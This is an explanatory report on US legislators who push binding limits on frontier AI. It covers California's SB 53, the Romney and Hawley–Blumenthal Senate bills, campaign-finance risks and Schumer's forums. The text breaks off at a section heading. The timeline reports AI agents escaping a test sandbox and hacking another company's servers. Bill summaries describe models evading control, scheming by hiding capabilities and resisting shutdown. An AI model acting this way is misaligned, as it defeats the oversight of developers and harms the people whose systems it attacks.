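# Legislators who champion limits on frontier AI, and the political risks they run

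## Frontier AI risk and how a legislator takes up an issue

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build at great expense. Since 2023 a small number of elected officials, most of them American, have tried to pass laws against catastrophic harm from these models, meaning mass death, billions of dollars in damage, or loss of human control over the systems. A few states have enacted such laws, but Congress had enacted none by the November 2026 elections. Until September 2026 most legislators left the subject to a few colleagues, and even now few support a halt to the development of more advanced AI. The content of the proposed laws helps explain this reluctance, as does the way American legislatures and elections treat the people who propose them.

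### What the law counts as frontier AI and as catastrophe

A law that targets the most capable AI models needs a test for which models those are, and the common test is a compute threshold, which is based on the number of operations used in training. California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many tasks. The number of operations is a proxy for capability, and training methods that need fewer operations could make it a poor one. The law therefore directs a state department to review the definition every year from 2027. SB 53 places its heavier duties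 only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and it must come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

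Other texts define the risk differently. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 puts the human toll at more than 100 people. New York's RAISE Act, in the version that the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares with the California law, requires the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. All these definitions include harms far smaller than human extinction, the subject of the most alarming warnings about AI. Fifty deaths is the scale of a bad train crash. A legislator can support SB 53 and still think that talk of extinction is overblown, but this distinction tends to get lost once a campaign starts. Catastrophic framing means arguing for AI rules mainly on the basis of catastrophic risk, rather than jobs, children, privacy or electricity prices.

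### Forms of restraint, from safety plans to a ban

Restraint can mean any legal limit on building or releasing frontier AI. From weakest to strongest, the forms are these:

1. Published safety plans. The developer writes down how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risk, publishes the plan and must then keep to it. SB 53 requires this of large developers, along with a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The company still sets its own standards.
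2. Incident reports. The developer must tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see only an anonymized annual summary.
3. Outside testing. Someone other than the developer examines the model. A bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, would have the Department of Energy run such a program. SB 53 only makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors; the earlier draft would have made audits compulsory from 2030.
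4. Licensing. The developer needs the government's permission. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed this in September 2023, and CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, lists a licensing regime under an independent oversight body among the five pillars of their framework.
5. Limits on computing power. The law caps how much computing power a developer may use. A compute threshold decides who has duties, whereas a cap forbids going further.
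6. A pause. Developers must stop work on more advanced AI until stated conditions hold.
7. A ban. The law forbids a kind of AI outright, with no built-in end. The usual target is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all fields.

The big change at licensing is that the government can refuse to let a company release a model, as it can under every stronger form. Under the weaker forms, the company makes that decision and the government finds out about it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that belongs near licensing on this scale, since it would let federal officials stop a release. The order is only rough, because a licensing office that turned down every application would amount to a pause.

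On September 29, 2026, the White House announced that AI executives had signed a voluntary commitment to certain safety values. No court could enforce the commitment, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

### Who counts as a champion

A champion writes or leads bills on AI and puts time and political standing into the issue, rather than just talking, signing or voting. Hawley is the clearest Republican example in Congress. Besides the testing bill, he introduced a bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). He also held a hearing on the subject on September 30, 2026, and his position there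 put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call.

A cosponsor adds their name to a bill that another legislator leads, as Blumenthal did with Hawley's testing bill. The term describes only his role on that bill. Over the longer run he is also a champion, because he helped write the 2023 framework and pressed for a vote on the testing bill.

A signatory adds their name to a letter, a pledge or a membership list. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the launch of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed in November 2026. Representatives George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer lead it. The other members are signatories, and their support is worth something, but joining the caucus does not mean they have written a bill.

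Other legislators criticize AI on different grounds. At Hawley's hearing, Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, spoke about fraud and harm to children. She also asked witnesses about incident reporting, so such a critic may well vote for a bill against catastrophic risk. The number of legislators who support these laws by late 2026 looks large if it includes every signatory, but is still close to zero if it includes only champions.

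### How a bill moves or dies

When a member of Congress introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, where the chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills get neither. A champion who chairs any committee or subcommittee will use that position. Hawley, for example, held his hearing on hacking by AI agents in the Disaster Management, District of Columbia and Census Subcommittee. Members of the minority party don't chair committees. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks (covered in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*), but her party did not control the committee's agenda.

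A bill with sponsors in both parties can get out of committee and still never reach a vote, because the leaders of the majority party control time on the floor. In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on their testing bill. Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day.

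In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes, because a smaller majority cannot end debate. Democrats will still face this requirement after their victory in November 2026. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the election that they might end up with 56 Senate seats, in which case a united party would need four Republican votes. The president can then veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump can still veto any federal AI law.

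An opponent can stop a bill by winning at any one of these points, so a supporter has to win at all of them. That can make a bill a poor use of a legislator's limited time, and it helps explain why the first laws came from the states, where a bill usually needs only a simple majority in each chamber. State bills can also be vetoed. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* records that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier version of SB 53 in 2024.

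Congress can also undo a state legislator's victory through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In November 2025 Republicans in Congress tried again to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The Senate draft that includes the power to block unsafe models would also override state laws. Preemption has become close to a condition of passing a federal bill, so a member of Congress who wants stronger federal rules may have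 to vote to override laws that a state legislator spent years getting passed.

### Party primaries and super PACs

Most American legislators have to win two elections to keep their seats: a primary, in which a party chooses its nominee, and the general election against other parties. In the general election, most voters follow the party label. Candidates in a primary share the same label, so voters rely more on what they have recently heard, much of it from advertising. Fewer people vote in primaries, so the same money reaches a larger share of them. A dollar therefore has more influence in a primary, although outside groups do not necessarily spend more on primaries overall, since close general elections also attract huge sums. In a district that one party always wins, the primary is the only election that can remove the incumbent, so a legislator whose seat looks safe in the general election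 may still have reason to worry about the primary.

Much of the outside money comes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or parties. Two 2010 court rulings, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*, made them possible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. In the 2016 elections, one person could give a candidate up to $2,700 per election but could give a super PAC any amount. Candidates may ask donors to give to a super PAC, but only in amounts within the ordinary contribution limits.

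Super PACs make independent expenditures. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, sets out the rules in *Making independent expenditures*. The message must urge the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate, and the spender must not have consulted a candidate or party in making it. To decide whether an outside group has illegally coordinated with a campaign, the FEC looks at who paid, what the message contained and how the two sides dealt with each other. All three tests must be met for there to be coordination. Using information from a public source does not count against the spender, so a campaign can post its favorite themes on its website and a friendly super PAC can lawfully use them.

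Super PACs must report their donors and spending, and their advertisements must name the committee that paid. The original source of the money can still stay hidden if it first passes through another organization. The advertisements also don't have to mention the issue the donors care about, so a committee with money from the AI industry can attack a candidate over immigration or taxes without mentioning AI. The same rules apply to committees that want AI regulation and committees that oppose it.

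The FEC could not enforce these rules during the 2026 campaign because it lacked a quorum. It needs four commissioners to approve enforcement and had two. In a court notice, the FEC (2026) dated the loss of its quorum to May 1, 2025. Greenwood reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026) that by December 2026 the backlog had passed 300 cases, nearly a third of which were approaching the five-year limit for bringing a case. The law still applied, and a restored commission could still act on violations from 2026, but a candidate who suspected illegal coordination in a spring primary could not get a ruling before the vote, or even before the end of the year.

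### What a legislator risks

Hostile spending is the most visible risk. A legislator who expects it may drop a bill before anyone spends a dollar.

Another risk is opposition from party leaders or the president, which was the more immediate one for Republicans in 2026. In September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax in a social media post that Solender quoted. A Republican who campaigns on that danger contradicts a president whose endorsement can decide a Republican primary. Such ridicule also adds to a separate risk, loss of credibility. Legislators who talk about fraud or harm to children can point to victims, but one who warns of a disaster that has not happened can look foolish, and more so with each year that it doesn't happen.

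Local economic interests matter where a district has an AI company or hopes for a data center, but they do not all favor the industry. According to Hashim, voters in November 2026 passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centers.

Ties to friendly funders can also hurt a champion. AI companies and their investors have paid for campaigns both for and against regulation. A candidate who benefits from a super PAC's spending risks being accused of working for its donors, whichever side they are on. The candidate also can't direct that spending, because the law forbids coordination.

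The most common risk may be that working on AI takes a legislator's time away from issues that win votes. An issue's salience is how much it weighs in a voter's choice, which is different from how much it worries the voter. Hashim judged that AI did not decide people's votes in 2026 outside certain local races and ballot measures.

Some of these risks are much easier to document than others. Spending appears in official filings and a president's anger in public posts, but a bill that a legislator never wrote, out of embarrassment or lack of time, leaves no record. This is partly why accounts of what happens to champions of AI limits tend to focus on money.

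### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- September 8, 2023: Blumenthal and Hawley announce their framework for licensing AI, which Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) summarizes.
- 2024: Newsom vetoes the forerunner of SB 53.
- September 29, 2025: SB 53 becomes law in California.
- June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan put forward their draft federal law with three years of preemption.
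- July 2026: AI agents from OpenAI break out of an isolated test environment and hack the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The founders of the House caucus later cite the incident, Wheatley reports.
- September 2026: Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warn publicly of existential risks from their companies' products. Solender finds several new bipartisan efforts in Congress within a week.
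- September 29, 2026: The White House announces the AI executives' voluntary safety commitment.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Associated Press figures in Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. They take control, and gain the power to subpoena, on January 3, 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*.
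- November 19, 2026: Twenty-six House members launch the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.
- December 1, 2026: A Senate committee advances two nominees who would restore the FEC's quorum.

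## Senate proposals for licensing and federal testing, 2023 to 2025

Before 2026, the most demanding federal proposals on frontier AI came from two small groups of senators. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican and his party's presidential nominee in 2012, led a group that wanted the government to check whether the most powerful models could help people build weapons or attack computer networks. The other group, Hawley and Blumenthal, proposed a broad licensing plan in 2023 and introduced a narrower bill on federal testing in 2025. The two groups' bills stalled in the same committee.

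### The Romney framework and its four dangers

On April 16, 2024, Romney published a framework with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Angus King, an independent from Maine. They sent it to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group, who ran Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's AI forums. The announcement from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, describes the framework as the first in Congress to deal only with the extreme risks of future AI models.

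The senators counted only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats as extreme risks, citing national security. They feared that foreign adversaries, terrorists or less sophisticated criminals would misuse a powerful model. They cited experts in government, industry and universities who thought AI could one day help such people develop weapons. This focus probably helped politically too, because federal agencies already work on all four threats and senators could warn about terrorists using pathogens without having to argue that AI itself might act against its developers.

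The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, wanted the senators to add that second danger to their framework. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praises the framework but argues that an AI system its operators cannot control could cause a catastrophe even if everyone using it means well. A test for weapons knowledge could miss this problem.

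The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), reproduced in full by AGORA, covers a model only if it meets two conditions. Its training must have used more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the senators took from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It must also be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators said nobody had yet built such a model, so the licensing rules would not have affected any product then on sale.

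Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing power would have to report big purchases and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. A developer would have to notify the government before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four dangers, and protect the model from theft and leaks. It would also need a license before release, which would determine how widely it could share the model. A low-risk model might qualify for open-source release, which lets anyone download it, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

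The senators offered four options for who would issue the licenses: the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, a new agency, or a new interagency body modeled on the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies. The Department of Energy's advantages were its national laboratories and its experience with very large computers and classified information.

### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

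In December 2024 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the framework into a bill, S. 5616. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would assign the work to a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. A Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience would run the office. The bill would authorize $50 million and add radiological threats to the framework's original four.

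The office would design a test, and developers would run it themselves and submit the results before releasing a covered model. The test would compare the model's output with what a person could do to create the same threat without a frontier model. This comparison makes sense because a model that only repeats what is in a library adds little danger. The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. It could block the release if it found the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks. It would have to explain why, and the developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

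This was weaker than the framework in one important respect. The framework barred anyone from releasing a frontier model without a license, while the bill let a developer that had run the test and notified the office go ahead unless the office stopped it. The office could also decide not to review the model at all. The text doesn't make clear whether a company would have to wait for a review to end before releasing the model. It forbids releasing models that the office has already prohibited and leaves the timing of other duties to later regulations. The bill also drops the duty to notify the government before training. The review applied only to release outside the developer's custody, so a company could have used a dangerous model internally without one.

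Under the bill, anyone who knowingly released a blocked model could go to prison for up to 10 years, and anyone who broke any of its rules could be fined up to $1 million a day.

The bill had no chance of becoming law in that Congress. The senators introduced it on December 19, 2024, two weeks before the session ended, and the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists no other action. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists this one as defunct. Romney had announced in September 2023 that he would not run again, and he left the Senate on the day the bill lapsed. His four cosponsors stayed, so the idea still had supporters in the Senate but had lost the senator who led the work.

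A bill introduced that late is in effect a draft for someone else to reuse, though a reader who saw only the text, with its prison terms and daily fines, could easily mistake it for the start of a legislative fight.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's hearings and licensing plan

Hawley and Blumenthal had started earlier. In 2023 Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified at their first AI hearing in May. According to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the chief executive of Anthropic and leading academics would testify at the second.

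The official record of that second hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that the two senators had different fears. Blumenthal said the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary". He spoke of machines that resist being turned off, engineered viruses and possible human extinction. He wanted a new agency that would both write rules and fund research into countermeasures. Hawley listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. His nightmare was that two or three corporations would control AI and act as governments of their own.

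They could still agree on what to do, partly because both thought Congress had failed to act on social media and was about to repeat the mistake with AI. Hawley had also proposed licensing on his own, rather than just going along with a Democrat's idea. Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) notes that the AI principles he released in June already included a licensing regime and a right for individuals to sue.

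Their joint framework followed in September. Its text, in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), goes much further than Romney's. It would require a license for sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and for models in high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get one, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release, controlling its data and reporting incidents. An independent body would audit applicants and track AI's effects on employment. The framework would also let victims sue AI companies, restrict exports of advanced AI to China and Russia, require labels on deepfakes and limit AI products for children.

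The senators' proposal was an outline rather than a bill, and it had no compute threshold. Its license for facial recognition would have covered many companies with no connection to frontier AI. The senators planned a third hearing for four days after the announcement, with executives from Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia and a law professor. Inside Privacy reported that Blumenthal hoped to have detailed legislation by the end of 2023. The senators' bill on testing advanced models took two more years, and it left out licensing.

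### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on September 29, 2025, the day SB 53 became law in California. The bill would cover anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system for commercial use that was trained with more than 10^26 operations, including anyone who starts a training run for such a system. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it.

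These developers would have to join an evaluation program, which the Department of Energy would set up within 90 days. If the department asked, they would have to hand over the system's code, its training data, details of how they built it, and its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which someone would need to copy it). A developer that did not comply could not lawfully release the system. The fine for breaking either rule is at least $1 million per day. S. 5616 had set that amount as the maximum, but this bill states no upper limit.

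The program would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, weaponization by an enemy, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming (deceiving operators, for instance by hiding capabilities). The term also covers serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets, so the bill includes Hawley's older concerns as well as Blumenthal's. Some of the tests would be classified. Expert testers would try to get past a model's safeguards as attackers would, and outside assessors would run their own evaluations where feasible. The developer would then receive a formal report.

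The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario seems much too loose. It includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that ignores a request to keep its answer short. The department would have to separate such failures from the dangerous ones with little guidance from the bill.

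The most important question about S. 2938 is what happens after a bad test result, and accounts differ. The bill has no approval step, though Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, wrote that developers would submit information for testing and "approval". A developer complies by taking part and providing what the Department of Energy requests, and nothing in the text lets the department refuse a release because a model did badly. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) is closer to the text when it describes a duty to submit product information before deployment. However, the bill never defines what taking part involves, so a strict Secretary of Energy might argue that a developer has not taken part until its tests are finished.

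The bill also defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be given, all three of these characteristics: it can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad goals in open-ended settings, it can match or exceed human performance across most domains, and it could potentially change its own functions in ways that might escape human control. The bill describes the last of these as a substantial and unprecedented risk to humanity. Matching humans in most domains is a lower bar than the usual meaning of the word, but the third condition makes danger part of the definition, so a system with superhuman abilities that could not modify itself in this way would not qualify.

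The department would use the definition to decide what to look for and plan for, and meeting it would not trigger a ban. If superintelligence seemed likely, the program would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". That phrase is remarkable in a Republican senator's bill, although it would only require the government to write down the option.

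S. 2938 would require the department to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment. The plan would summarize the test results, recommend standards and licensing requirements, propose ways to monitor computing hardware, and assess whether the tested systems might escape oversight or threaten humanity's existence. The department would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would thus delay a decision on licensing, an idea proposed in 2023, until Congress had evidence for or against it.

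### The 2026 letter and the state of both bills

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, shows no later action. In their September 2026 letter, Hawley and Blumenthal tried to get past this inaction by appealing directly to congressional leaders. They wrote that swarms of AI agents had hacked public websites and systems, removing any doubt about the damage such agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted by Solender). By then employees of the leading companies had warned publicly of extinction, and the senators could expect more attention than a year earlier.

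The proposals did not get a vote before the election. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance of action before then essentially gone. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he saw no proposal ready for a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was working on a different bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, so he had little reason to spend committee time on someone else's. If S. 2938 does not pass before January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

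| | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations that is general-purpose or designed for weapons-related or cyber output | Building or owning a commercial AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Authority | New office in the Department of Commerce, with power to block a release | Department of Energy, with power to demand information and test, but no stated power to block a release over test results |
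| Sanction | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a blocked model | At least $1 million a day |
| Sponsors | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | Hawley, Blumenthal |
| Furthest stage | Referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, December 2024 | Referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Critics of S. 2938 worry more about what it could lead to than about its immediate demands. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a specialist blog, accepts that the bill gives the Department of Energy no power to regulate AI. But it argues that compulsory disclosure with heavy fines is regulation in practice, and that it would certainly grow into an active regulatory program. It also notes that the bill provides no new money. The bill's text gives some support to the argument about regulation,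 since the plan for Congress must recommend licensing requirements. But the sponsors don't hide this. The bill's stated purpose is to base later decisions about regulation on actual tests, and Congress would still have to pass another law before anyone needed a license.

In September 2026 Hawley presented S. 2938 as modest, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". Trump had signed an executive order that year asking leading companies to let the government review new models 30 days before release, which The Dispatch described as voluntary. On this account, the bill would make an existing practice compulsory. But it also calls for plans to nationalize the industry, and it is unclear from the text which of these Hawley cares about, or how much of the bill he would give up for a vote.

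Romney's group answered the complaint about burden mainly by keeping the rules narrow. The rules covered only the largest models and a short list of threats, and S. 5616 states that new requirements should not keep new companies out of the market. The narrow scope also answers part of the worry about capture, in which large firms turn regulation to their own advantage, either by influencing the regulator or because they can afford lawyers and paperwork that smaller rivals cannot. A threshold of 10^26 operations protects most small firms from these compliance costs, at least while training at that scale remains expensive.

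The 2023 Hawley–Blumenthal framework called for strong conflict-of-interest rules to keep the licensing body's staff from moving back and forth between it and the companies. S. 2938 has no such rules. The sponsors also relied on the industry for advice. Blumenthal said that top executives and experts would "help us shape legislation" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Technical rules would be hard to write without them, but a test that the government designs with the companies' help may be one they can easily pass. This risk was greater under S. 5616 than under S. 2938, because S. 5616 would have had developers run the tests themselves.

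Republican leaders most often object by citing the race with China. Speaker Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI development, and that companies could regulate themselves. Roll Call reported that two Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, stressed the same competition at his September 30 hearing. This is a serious argument against a pause, but it has less force against these bills, since neither would stop American companies from training new models. S. 5616 limits the delay for a first review to 90 days, although a decision to block a model could last much longer.

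The sponsors can also reply that parts of their proposals are aimed at China. Romney's framework would have required chip sellers to check foreign customers and developers to guard their models against theft, and his group put "American dominance" in the title of the bill. The 2023 Hawley–Blumenthal framework called for export controls. Critics could have attacked S. 2938 on security, however, because it would let the Department of Energy collect the weights of the most powerful American models, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal, without setting specific rules for protecting them.

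### Why these senators could take the position

Romney had announced his retirement seven months before he published the framework, so neither Trump nor a hostile super PAC could threaten him in a primary. Retirement can't explain the others' support, though. King was on the ballot in November 2024, seven months after he signed the framework, and won. For him and Jerry Moran, the narrow focus on weapons probably mattered more, because few voters object to keeping nuclear and biological weapons away from terrorists.

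When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, neither would face voters for at least three years. Connecticut had reelected Blumenthal in 2022 by about 15 points, and Missouri had reelected Hawley in 2024 by about 14. Because senators serve six-year terms, opponents could not try to unseat Hawley until 2030. A House member who took the same position would face a primary within two years.

Their committee posts also gave them a public platform, since in 2023 they could call AI executives to testify without anyone's permission. In 2026 Hawley used a different subcommittee to investigate OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face hack and sent Altman 16 questions, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Altman declined an invitation to the September 30 hearing, and OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before. None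 of this advanced S. 2938, because the bill is in the Commerce Committee and Hawley's subcommittee has no control over it.

Hawley had the further advantage of already fighting the technology companies over other issues. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) describes his campaign about children, jobs and electricity bills. Hawley said that meeting parents whose children had come to harm after talking to chatbots had hardened his view that Congress must regulate AI. He had proposed bills to limit minors' access to chatbots, to make companies disclose layoffs caused by AI, and to stop them from training models on copyrighted work. In June 2026 he attacked big companies, including AI firms, at the Teamsters union's convention, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). AI Directory's *Hawley urges Republicans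 reject pro-AI super PAC money* summarizes a Financial Times interview in which he urged Republicans to refuse money from pro-AI super PACs.

Hawley does not depend on warnings of catastrophe. If a voter in Missouri finds talk of superintelligence ridiculous, he can talk about her electricity bill. Sponsoring a bill like S. 2938 is therefore less politically risky for him than for a senator whose whole case rests on a disaster that hasn't happened. His other arguments also make it hard to judge how committed he is to preventing that disaster. Three years of hearings, bills and letters are better evidence than the wording of any one text, but most of them are also consistent with mainly wanting to curb corporate power.

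### What the position cost Hawley

Axios' *Hawley's moves toward 2028 bid annoy White House* (January 2026) is the best account of Hawley's standing with his party. Trump had called him a "second-tier senator" after Hawley supported a ban on stock trading by politicians. Later, after a vote to limit Trump's military authority in Venezuela, Trump posted that Hawley and four other Republicans should never win office again. Neither attack was about AI. Trump's allies listed more than half a dozen other breaks with the president, including Hawley's opposition to blocking state AI laws but not S. 2938.

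Hawley also had allies in the one AI dispute that annoyed the White House. Fortune's *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (2025) names Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas among those who opposed Trump's plan. Hawley was more isolated on federal rules for frontier models, and he chose his words carefully. The Dispatch reported that he avoided criticizing Trump when he attacked the AI industry at a conservative think tank's gala in 2026, a few hours after the president signed the order on voluntary reviews.

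People close to Hawley also saw benefits. They told Axios that his positions polled well in Missouri, including those that contradicted Trump's, and that he would need some disagreements with the White House if he wanted to run against Vice President JD Vance in 2028. Hawley's allies are likely to describe a quarrel as a strategy. But if they are right, AI gives him a way to stand out in a presidential primary, which wouldn't help a House Republican who only wants to keep his seat.

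## Schumer's AI Insight Forums and the House AI Task Force

While Hawley and Blumenthal held public hearings, the leaders of both chambers set up bipartisan groups to work out what Congress should do about AI. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the majority leader, ran nine closed meetings in the autumn of 2023 and published a plan the following May. House leaders created a task force in 2024, and it reported that December. Unlike any of the champions, the leaders behind these groups decided which bills reached the floor, but neither group proposed a binding limit on frontier AI.

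### How the forums worked

Schumer announced the AI Insight Forums in June 2023, arguing that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was inadequate (Miller 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). Each forum was a closed-door discussion among 15 to 20 or more guests that any senator could attend, whereas at an ordinary hearing the members of one committee question a few witnesses in public. Schumer moderated with three colleagues: Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

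Public hearings on AI continued alongside the forums. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who spoke at the December forum on catastrophic risk, had already testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in July, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee record. But the leadership waited for the forums to finish before moving ahead with its own effort. Rounds did not say it was time for the committees to step in until after the last forum.

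The guests at the first and most famous forum, on September 13, included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, along with the president of the AFL-CIO union federation, the heads of the Writers Guild and a teachers' union, civil rights leaders and a few researchers. About 60% of the guests came from well-known technology companies, by Miller's count. More than 65 senators attended, but they could not ask questions. According to Fortune (2023), Musk and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt raised existential risks, and the head of IBM opposed the licensing that other companies favored. An attendee told the magazine that independent assessments of AI systems had broad support. When Schumer asked whether government had a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand.

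Later guest lists were more mixed. Of the 108 people who took part in the first six forums, Miller counts 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The last forum, on national security, was less mixed, with two civil liberties groups and one union among its 21 guests. Altogether, more than 150 experts took part in the forums.

Hawley refused to attend the first forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party" for big technology companies, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended but objected to shutting out the press and keeping senators silent. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared the forum to asking beer distributors how to solve problems with alcohol, according to Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans* (2023). Schumer replied that senators needed to hear from experts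 on a highly technical subject, Fortune (2023) noted. The organizers also published written statements from the guests, so readers can compare what the experts asked for with what the senators later proposed.

### The forum on "doomsday scenarios"

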